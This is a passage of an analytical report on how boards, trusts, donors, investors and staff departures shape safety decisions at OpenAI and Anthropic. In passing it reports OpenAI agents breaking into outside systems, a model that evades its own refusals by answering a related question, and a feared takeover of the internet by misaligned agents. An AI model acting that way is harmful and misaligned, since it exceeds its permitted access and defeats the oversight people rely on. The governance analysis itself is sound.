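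The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly encouraged this limited rollout. If so, it is the only known case of the trust giving its view on a particular model. It would also fit Kahn's description of the trustees' role as advising Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. But no sworn testimony like Kolter's supports the report, and the trustees would have affected the decision only if Anthropic had been planning a wider release, or was undecided, when they spoke.

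The timing suggests that any influence the trustees had came from persuasion. Anthropic made the announcement a week before the trust's appointees became a board majority, so the trustees couldn't have relied on them to outvote the other directors. The trustees could have threatened to fill the empty seat with someone who would insist on caution, but nobody has reported such a threat.

Anthropic's executives may well have reached the same decision without any advice. Fortune compares it to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to initially withhold a model called GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce convincing fake text. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI then. OpenAI had no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, so a developer evidently doesn't need one to hold back a model.

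There were also business reasons to start small. A company preparing to sell shares had a lot to lose if criminals used its newest model to break into a bank, and the scheme gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to Mythos. The trustees may still have mattered by strengthening the position of people inside Anthropic who already wanted to wait, which is probably how advisers most often have an effect.

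### Few cases, told by interested people

The known cases can't show how often boards intervene, because the public learned about them more or less by accident. Kolter described the committee's delays because Musk had sued over a different matter. OpenAI's failures in testing came out after its agents attacked a company that noticed and went to the police. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, the failures might never have been disclosed.

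Most of the people who described these episodes had an interest in how they came across, so the points on which opponents agree are more reliable. Altman and the directors who dismissed him agree that trust had broken down, and OpenAI and its critics agree that the committee has asked for delays and got them. OpenAI's admission that staff missed early signs of the agents' behaviour is also more reliable, because the company had good reason to play this down. Claims that only one side makes, such as the alleged release of GPT-4 Turbo without a review, are more doubtful.

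The delays show that a board's veto can work. A committee with the legal power to halt a release asked for more time and got it. But management didn't resist that request, whereas the directors who challenged a determined chief executive in 2023 lost within four days. There is no public case of directors holding back a model that a chief executive was determined to release.

The board's defeat in 2023 doesn't mean that the committee would lose a fight over a release. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened the jobs and wealth of nearly everyone at OpenAI, while delaying one model would affect most employees very little. Staff who rebelled over the dismissal might accept a delay without complaint. The 2025 agreement with California also gives the committee an explicit right to order a halt, so executives would find it harder to describe such an order as a coup.

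A developer can test a committee's power to halt a release before a crisis, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want independent observers to watch the test. OpenAI could rehearse such an order from its committee and time how long it takes to reach the engineers. The rehearsal would show whether the directors get the information they need and whether staff know whose orders to follow, but not whether a chief executive would obey when billions of dollars depended on the release.

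## Philanthropic funding and its limits

The committee that obtained those delays belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, which was the whole organization in its first years. Donors paid for its staff and computers, and at least two wanted a say in running it. Since 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has been a major funder itself. It is one of the richest grantmakers in the world, and nearly all its wealth is shares in the company it oversees.

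### Elon Musk's $38 million

Musk was OpenAI's main early funder and co-chaired its board until 2018. His donations of about $38 million seem to have come without conditions. OpenAI's lawyer told a jury in 2026 that Musk had placed no restrictions on them, and Musk's former chief of staff testified that he had never heard of any, according to KTVU. Musk could argue with the other founders or stop donating, but he had no contract to enforce.

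Musk wanted more control. Altman testified that the founders had agreed they needed more money for computing power. When they discussed forming a for-profit company, Musk at first suggested that he should have 90% of the shares. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Musk also tried repeatedly to have Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI. The other founders refused. Musk left in 2018, and his contributions ended in September 2020.

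By 2019, OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm. It later explained that building artificial general intelligence would take "far more resources than we'd initially imagined", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Losing Musk, its main donor, probably added to the pressure, but the founders were already discussing a for-profit company before he left, so his departure can't be the whole cause.

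At the trial, Musk's lawyer suggested that OpenAI could have kept relying on donations, since Stanford University had raised more than $3 billion in a year. Altman said he didn't believe he could have done anything to get much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit. Donations of $3 billion a year would have been plenty in 2019, when Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was $1 billion, but would be far too little now. OpenAI has since promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft, which is equal to about 83 years of donations at that rate.

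There is little sign that Musk's money made OpenAI more careful. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that at a February 2018 staff meeting about Musk's departure, Musk seemed to want to build artificial general intelligence very fast because he feared somebody else would misuse it. Achiam said he objected that this was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, so he isn't a neutral witness. But if his account is right, Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, was behaving like a high-enmity team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which fear of a rival's victory gives teams a reason to cut safety.

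### A board seat for $30 million

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, tried a more deliberate approach. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy put more weight on the partnership than on the money. It hoped to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance.

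OpenAI and Open Philanthropy already had close ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis launched Anthropic.

OpenAI made several major decisions while Karnofsky was a director. In 2018 it published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. In 2019 it initially withheld GPT-2. It also created its for-profit arm and accepted an investment from Microsoft. No public record shows what Karnofsky said or how he voted on any of these decisions, so it would be speculative to claim that the grant led to either the charter or the Microsoft deal.

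Not For Private Gain reported that the charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, with the promise intact, but that OpenAI had given little indication of how it now viewed that promise.

A more plausible effect of the grant came after the money had run out. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Altman two years later. Four of the six directors supported his removal, so a different person in her seat could have produced a tie. However, Open Philanthropy had no formal right to choose Karnofsky's successor, and Toner might have become a director without the grant. Even if the grant led to her vote, Altman returned within days.

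Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI came with a board seat. Nvidia committed $30 billion in 2026, a thousand times as much, but the OpenAI Foundation still appoints every director.

### Anthropic's early backers

Some of Anthropic's first investors also cared about AI risk, but they bought shares instead of donating. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on the dangers of AI, led a $124 million round in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million the next year. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a prominent funder of work on AI risk and other causes linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good.

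FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In 2024 the people winding up FTX sold its stake for about $1.3 billion to repay customers, and the largest buyer was a company linked to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. If the shares had carried votes, those votes could have gone to the highest bidder, regardless of the buyer's views on safety.

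Tallinn's percentage stake in Anthropic shrank as the company sold more shares. Moskovitz also invested. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four directors in 2023 but has since left the board. There is no public case of any of these backers changing a decision about a model.

Philanthropic funders may have mattered most by helping Anthropic start with investors who didn't object to its priorities. This is hard to test because nobody knows whether ordinary investors would have refused the same terms in 2021.

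### The OpenAI Foundation's fortune

OpenAI's nonprofit grew from about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 to about $167 billion by the end of the year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report on the nonprofit's tax filing. Shares in OpenAI Group made up $140.2 billion of the total, and rights to further shares made up the other $26.8 billion. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit holds a warrant for additional shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone.

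The Foundation's fortune has probably grown since. OpenAI's investment round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake was then worth about $190 billion, assuming that all the money in the round bought new shares and so diluted the stake from 26% to 22.3%.

The Foundation has given away very little of this so far, though its giving is speeding up. In 2025 it granted about $41 million. Nearly all of that went to 208 community organisations for purposes such as AI literacy and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). In March 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported that by December it had approved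 $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, its term for helping society cope with AI's risks. It has set no public deadline and hasn't said how much will go to each.

Not For Private Gain argues that the pace is too slow. A private foundation in the United States must spend about 5% of its assets a year, which would be $9.5 billion on assets of $190 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026, and a funder that believed this would have good reason to spend faster.

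### Whether the shares compromise the overseer

If a delayed release lowered OpenAI's share price by 1%, the Foundation's shares would lose about $1.4 billion in value, more than it planned to give away in a year. The directors who can order such a delay are also responsible for an Alzheimer's research programme that depends on those shares for funding.

OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues doesn't entirely remove financial pressure on safety decisions, because the Foundation pays for its charitable work with returns from its investment in the company. A director could sincerely believe that a fall in the share price would harm humanity by leaving less money for charity.

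Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's interests were more clearly separate. Rose Chan Loui, a legal scholar, discussed with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast, how OpenAI's business, staff and investors were in direct financial conflict with the nonprofit that owned the business over how much it should receive. Now that the nonprofit has its shares, it gains along with the others when the price rises. Altman presented this as an advantage at the trial, saying that the more the business could raise, the more the nonprofit would benefit.

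Critics quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrast this with earlier deals in which nonprofit health-care organisations became businesses. Those deals created foundations, such as the California Endowment, independent of the companies that generated their wealth. But copying that model completely would have had a drawback for the public, because such a foundation would have had no power to halt a release.

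As Fortune (2026) points out, the OpenAI Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still control the board. It would then have no financial reason to prefer an early release. Selling so much stock in an unlisted company would be difficult, and the Foundation would miss any later rise in value. But it could sell gradually, particularly after a stock market listing, and each sale would reduce its conflict of interest.

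The shares also give the Foundation a reason to fear disasters, since a catastrophe traced to OpenAI could ruin the company. That reason is weaker than it should be, because the company would bear only part of the harm. There is no evidence that the share price has swayed the Safety and Security Committee, and the delays Kolter described show that directors have sometimes accepted setbacks to the company.

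### What the grants pay for

The best defence of the arrangement is that it pays for things no company would. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the Foundation's resilience programme, argues in *Resilience in the age of AI* that solving the technical problem of making models do what people intend is no longer enough. He wants independent bodies to evaluate models, public systems to check how safely companies deploy them, and better defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks. Within a few months of starting, he was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

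Some of this work has no obvious paying customer. The Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for signs of new outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs. An early warning would benefit everyone, including people who hadn't paid, so a company would struggle to charge for it. Governments could fund the work, but a philanthropic grant can arrive sooner.

The defence is weaker for some other spending. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their part with company money. If OpenAI would otherwise have done the same, the Foundation's grant saved the company money and added nothing for the public.

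*Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* describes a larger worry, that the grants distract the Foundation from overseeing OpenAI's safety decisions. The Foundation began hiring full-time staff in March 2026, and three of the five people it named then had worked at OpenAI. Their jobs were to make grants and run the organisation, not to oversee those decisions. Lack of money can't be the obstacle, because twenty analysts at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of what the Foundation planned to give away.

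Grants could weaken OpenAI's own safeguards. Executives who believe the world is better defended against pandemics may feel freer to release a model that can provide detailed information about viruses, and the company could cite the Foundation's grants when critics ask for costly precautions. Neither effect has been shown to happen, and a biological attack could still do serious harm despite a grant for outbreak monitoring.

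### Donations beside the cost of a frontier model

Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Musk's donations would have covered about a third of that. Training costs have since grown far beyond what donors usually give.

| Money | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million |
| Musk's donations to OpenAI, up to 2020 | About $38 million |
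| The OpenAI Foundation's first resilience grants, 2026 | More than $130 million |
| The OpenAI Foundation's planned spending in the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion |
| The OpenAI Foundation's commitment to health and resilience, with no deadline | $25 billion |
| OpenAI's investment round, March 2026 | $122 billion |
| OpenAI's promised purchases from Microsoft, 2025 | $250 billion |

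Ordinary philanthropy can therefore no longer keep a frontier developer running, so donors have little leverage when they threaten to withdraw. Donations go much further in testing and research. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in 2023, had just over $10 million, which was enough to attract more than 100 proposals in one round, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

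### Nonprofit developers and evaluators

A few nonprofits still build models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), founded by the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes its models along with their training data and code. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero the same year with about $30 million from donors. It is developing a system called Scientist AI. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the project aims to improve how models judge the reliability of information and to make their reasoning easier to inspect.

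Neither LawZero nor Ai2 competes to build the most capable general-purpose model, so they rarely face the decisions that OpenAI's committee does. Their budgets almost rule out competing, but their convictions also explain the choice. Bengio was warning about AI agents before he had LawZero's donors, and Ai2's openness suits a research institute whether or not a donor asks for it. The two organisations are weak evidence that a nonprofit would act more cautiously at the frontier. OpenAI, the only large developer there to start as a nonprofit, changed its structure to raise money.

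The same few funders appear repeatedly. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, both supported LawZero, and the Foundation's head of life sciences came from Coefficient Giving. LawZero also receives money from a British government research programme to which OpenAI has contributed, reportedly $7.5 million. A researcher who offended two or three of these funders could find it hard to replace them. There is no public case of one of them dictating a finding, but if a researcher avoided a subject awkward for a funder, there would be no public record of it.

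SecureBio is an unusually good test case because a separate division of it evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's. In April 2026, while the Foundation was still considering the $17.2 million grant, that division published an assessment of GPT-5.5. It found that on several tests the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question, then supplied the information by answering a closely related one. The division's leaders knew about the pending application, and SecureBio still received the grant.

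Even though one report was critical, SecureBio could face subtler pressure on later ones, when it may want the grant renewed. OpenAI itself paid for the GPT-5.5 assessment, which ties the evaluators to the company more directly than the grant does.

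## Investors, computing commitments and stock market listings

Donors supply only a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Investors, customers and suppliers of computing power provide the rest, and they all expect something in return. They could put pressure on safety decisions in several ways, and voting is probably the weakest.

### Votes, funding rounds and shares

Outside investors can't outvote the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's founders, and would struggle to get their way in court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake until the case ends. At recent share prices, that stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. The rule equally hinders investors who think the trustees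 are too timid and those who think they are too strict.

Investors have more influence over a company that will soon need more money from them. The financial newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron made public and the *Financial Times* verified. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so OpenAI had to cover about three-fifths of its costs from outside funding or savings.

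In 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but kept the right to cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't reorganise its ownership by the end of the year. OpenAI reorganised in October. The condition concerned who could profit from the company, not what it did with its models. No investor is publicly known to have made funding depend on a model release in a similar way.

Shares also give founders and staff a personal interest in the company's share price. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic's shares reached $114.99 on their first day of trading and fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon. If each founder holds 240 million shares, as Lichtenberg estimated, that drop cost each of them $4.8 billion on paper. Their pledge to give most of this wealth away weakens the personal motive, but a lower share price would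 also leave less money for their charities.

A listing could also make employees less sensitive to the share price. Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so much of their wealth depends on the company's valuation. Once Anthropic's employees are free to sell shares and invest the money elsewhere, delaying a model would put less of their wealth at risk.

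### Computing bills that don't wait for a model

Anthropic's largest obligations are to the companies that supply its computing power. Estimates of the total vary with the date and with what they include:

| Source | Date in 2026 | Commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* | September | $518 billion |
| Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* | October | $542–567 billion |
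| Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* | October | At least $475 billion for cloud computing; up to $750 billion with chip leases |
| Zinner, from the final prospectus | November | About $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure |

Anthropic must pay much of the money it has committed to cloud providers even if it uses little computing power. But about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future business, equal to roughly 2% of the cloud commitments that Kahn counts.

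Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. If a safety problem delayed a model that customers were waiting for, revenue might stop growing while the bills continued to rise. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, the core of Anthropic's business plan. On that reading, Anthropic is relying on one of the most dangerous uses of AI to pay its suppliers. The company claims it will lose to rivals without recursive self-improvement.

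Anthropic's commitments put little immediate financial pressure on it. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. Together with the $131 billion it already had, that would cover the year's commitments three and a half times. Revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and a year at that rate would nearly cover them too. But most of the commitments fall due later, and Anthropic expects its growth to slow.

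Sharma suggests that before any launch, a board should ask its finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost. At the coming year's rate, Anthropic's commitments for 90 days come to about $17 billion, or 7% of its reserves. The company could afford this even if it sold nothing during the delay. The delay would also affect revenue targets and executives' pay, which could matter more to the people making the decision.

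### Suppliers who are also shareholders and rivals

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, but neither had ordinary votes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, buy its models and develop competing ones. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn things about its business that help them compete, according to Forlini.

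A supplier like Google wouldn't necessarily want Anthropic to hurry. If Anthropic delayed a model, Google's stake in Anthropic might lose value, but Google's own models would face less competition. Anthropic would still owe Google for much of the computing power it had reserved. Google could gain or lose overall, depending on how long the delay lasted and where customers went in the meantime.

Suppliers' loans and investments may create a clearer incentive to expand quickly. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. AMD paid $2.5 billion early, at the listing, but the rest depends on those milestones. A developer that slowed its expansion to improve security would have to wait for such money. But it could install the chips on time and use them for safety research, so the milestones don't directly penalise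 caution about a model.

In 2025, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which was both a major shareholder and a supplier of computing power. Microsoft could have hurt OpenAI badly by withholding that computing power, but there is no public evidence that it ever threatened to do so over a safety decision.

### Safety rules that loosen when rivals do

Several developers have rewritten their safety frameworks while raising very large sums. Critics could reasonably suspect that investors influenced the changes, particularly where the new rules let a company relax its safeguards. The table lists some of the main financial events alongside rule changes and decisions about models.

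| Date | Money | Safety rules and decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion | Anthropic adds a clause that lets it lower safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Alphabet plans about $75 billion of capital spending for the year | Google DeepMind makes some of its protections depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
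| March–April 2025 | OpenAI announces a round of up to $40 billion | OpenAI adds its own clause about rivals 15 days later |
| September 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for, and addresses models that might resist being shut down |
| February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion | Anthropic drops its promise to stop training if safeguards fall behind 12 days later |
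| March–April 2026 | OpenAI raises $122 billion | Anthropic withholds Mythos from general release |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rules out a listing in 2026 | Anthropic promises outside evaluators access similar to that of employees |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares | Anthropic announces a training delay 11 days later |

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the safety framework that had committed it since 2023 to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate for the next level of danger. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited slow progress on regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

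The other companies gave similar reasons. Google DeepMind argued that some protections do little for society unless every developer with comparable models adopts them. OpenAI's clause also depends on what rivals release. None of them mentioned investors, though a company under pressure from investors would be unlikely to say so.

The dates are poor evidence that investors caused these changes. Anthropic announced at least seven large investments or share sales between November 2024 and November 2026, so a date picked at random from that period would have about an even chance of falling within 30 days of one of them. The February revision also came in the week when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models peaked, so its timing is just as suggestive of a political cause.

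Google DeepMind has no funding rounds, yet it made some protections conditional on rivals' behaviour two months before OpenAI did. A developer can therefore adopt such a clause without depending on outside funding. The three companies may have copied one another, or reached the same conclusion because they faced the same rivals.

Investors could still have contributed indirectly by funding those rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, each extra team gives the others more reason to cut safety. Each team at the frontier now needs billions of dollars, so investment in OpenAI or xAI might have weakened Anthropic's promise. The date of Anthropic's own funding round can't show whether this happened.

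Anthropic made its current exception harder to use. The chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, ordinarily decide whether an assessment of a model's risks is adequate. Sharma reports that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the assessment if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. The trust's charter rights do not include this power. But the requirement is in a policy that Anthropic has already revised several times, and Sharma asks who makes sure that executives obtain the approvals before going ahead.

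### OpenAI postpones its listing

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026. In September, Altman ruled out listing that year. He told *Fortune* that concerns about safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, calls his statement the first on-the-record confirmation of the delay.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). This suggests he thought a listing would make that work harder, perhaps through pressure from shareholders or demands on executives' time. He said this even though he had reason to reassure future shareholders.

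OpenAI had other good reasons to delay its listing, and an executive who cared only about the eventual share price might have made the same choice. The company had lost more than $20 billion on its operations in 2025. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and it would have had to explain the legal and financial risks in a prospectus while members of Congress were still asking questions. It had also raised $122 billion in March, so it didn't need money from public investors yet.

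Postponing the listing also didn't require OpenAI to hold back any model. The day before the interview, the company launched a version of ChatGPT for banks and other financial firms, built on its new Astra model. OpenAI had slowed its training in August, but it did so after specific concerns about hacking and before Altman ruled out the listing.

### Anthropic asks for a slower race, then lists

Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, which it said gave it "the option to go public" (Anthropic, 2026). It continued towards a listing even as its chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

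In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing progress in AI's capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what large groups of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

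Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But the only step he committed Anthropic to take alone was to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. He wanted companies, and later countries, to coordinate on the slowdown itself.

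*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that the call for a slowdown came from Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader might well benefit from an agreement under which everyone slows down and nobody overtakes it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, quotes Anthropic's earlier argument that if one developer paused alone, "It would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider public deliberation.

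Mowshowitz found the same position in the October prospectus. He concluded that Anthropic would accept the evaluators but wouldn't slow down by itself, and thought the document played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and partly to attract investors, so the document may be a poor guide to what executives would do.

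Anthropic listed on 19 November in a record share sale. Its new shareholders had paid $83 a share and would expect the company to grow. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, had told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). She wondered whether developers would reconsider their safeguards as competition grew, including from less restricted Chinese models.

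### The six-week training delay

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had not promised this delay in September.

Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files that would let a thief run it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic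 would wait longer if necessary.

The delay counts against the simple prediction that new shareholders would immediately make Anthropic less cautious. But executives may have decided on it before the shares began trading, since Amodei said only that they had made the decision "recently". He didn't mention any role for the board, the trust or investors.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so its researchers can keep finding better methods while they wait and then use them in the delayed run.

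Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. This is an experiment, and it could matter more than the training delay. The group estimates the effects on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated |
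| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the figure for the longer wait assumes that the rule applies to every improvement in a model from January 2027. They also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop someone from stealing its next model, the delay could prevent a disaster without changing the date of any milestone.

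Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave up much by the delay. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a normal break between models. The evaluators Anthropic has let into the company might be able to settle the question by comparing the delay with the company's earlier training plans.

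### Whether restraint has to be cheap

Amodei wrote that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" many times for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice.

The record can be read as showing that developers hold back only when it costs them little. A rough calculation suggests that the training delay fits this reading. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If having an older model for that long reduced its sales by a tenth, an invented figure, it would lose about $800 million, or less than 1% of what it had just raised.

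The limited release of Mythos also seems, in hindsight, to have cost Anthropic little. The company's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, while it kept Mythos from the general public. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion about four months later. Investors evidently didn't punish the company for withholding its most capable model. Executives couldn't have been sure of that in April, though, so the decision may have taken more courage than it now appears.

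Amodei's remark about choosing to drive at 90 miles per hour suggests, more hopefully, that plenty of capital makes it easier for a developer to be cautious. The training delay fits this, since Anthropic had more cash than ever. But less than two weeks after raising $30 billion, the company weakened its promise to pause, and Google DeepMind made some protections depend on its rivals despite Alphabet's profits. OpenAI slowed its training in August even though it had lost far more money than it earned the year before. Capital may help a company to wait, but these cases give little reason to think that it makes a company more willing to do so.

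The two readings are also hard to separate because the significance of a loss depends on how much money a company has. An $800 million loss is minor for Anthropic today but would have been ruinous in 2021. A better test would be a delay that made a rich developer give up something it badly wanted, such as its lead over a rival or a revenue target it had given to shareholders. As early as January, Anthropic could have to decide whether to accept such a delay, if its security and alignment work isn't finished and a competitor is selling a stronger model.

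## Departures of leaders and safety staff

Whether a company accepts a costly delay depends partly on whether the people who would argue for one still work there. OpenAI has lost many of its best-known safety specialists since 2024, and critics often treat each departure as a sign that the company has become less careful. Checking that requires looking at the kind of departure, what happened to the person's work, and how OpenAI handled its next models.

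### What a departure can change

A new chief executive or owner can change who has the final say on a release. At OpenAI, a new chief executive could replace the whole Safety Advisory Group within a year without changing any rules. A new head of safety changes who collects the evidence and argues for caution, but the same chief executive still decides. Closing a safety team may change very little if its members do the same work for another manager, or a great deal if the work stops.

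The most obvious effect of a departure is lost knowledge. Someone who has tested models for years knows which results to distrust, and a replacement needs time to learn this. The board may also become less informed. OpenAI's directors in 2023 learned of problems largely from people inside the company, and they would have learned less if those people had already left.

Departures can also leave a company without internal opposition. If a head of safety leaves after losing an argument, their successor may be slower to object, and other employees may conclude that objecting is useless or bad for their careers. But a public resignation sometimes has the opposite effect, because it embarrasses the company and gives directors a reason to ask questions.

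A developer's priorities can change before a departure as well as after it. A chief executive who wants faster releases might cut a safety team's computing power, and the team's leader might resign months later. Outsiders would see the resignation first and could easily mistake it for the cause of the change in priorities.

### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI divided its safety work among three teams in late 2023, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on controlling AI smarter than people, and Preparedness on assessing models for dangerous abilities. Two smaller teams were less involved in individual releases. AGI Readiness advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence, and Mission Alignment explained the company's mission to staff and the public.

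| Date | Departure or closure | Where the work went | Decisions around then or soon after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left; Superalignment closed | Partly to other teams | The board created a safety committee, which reviewed o1 before its release in September |
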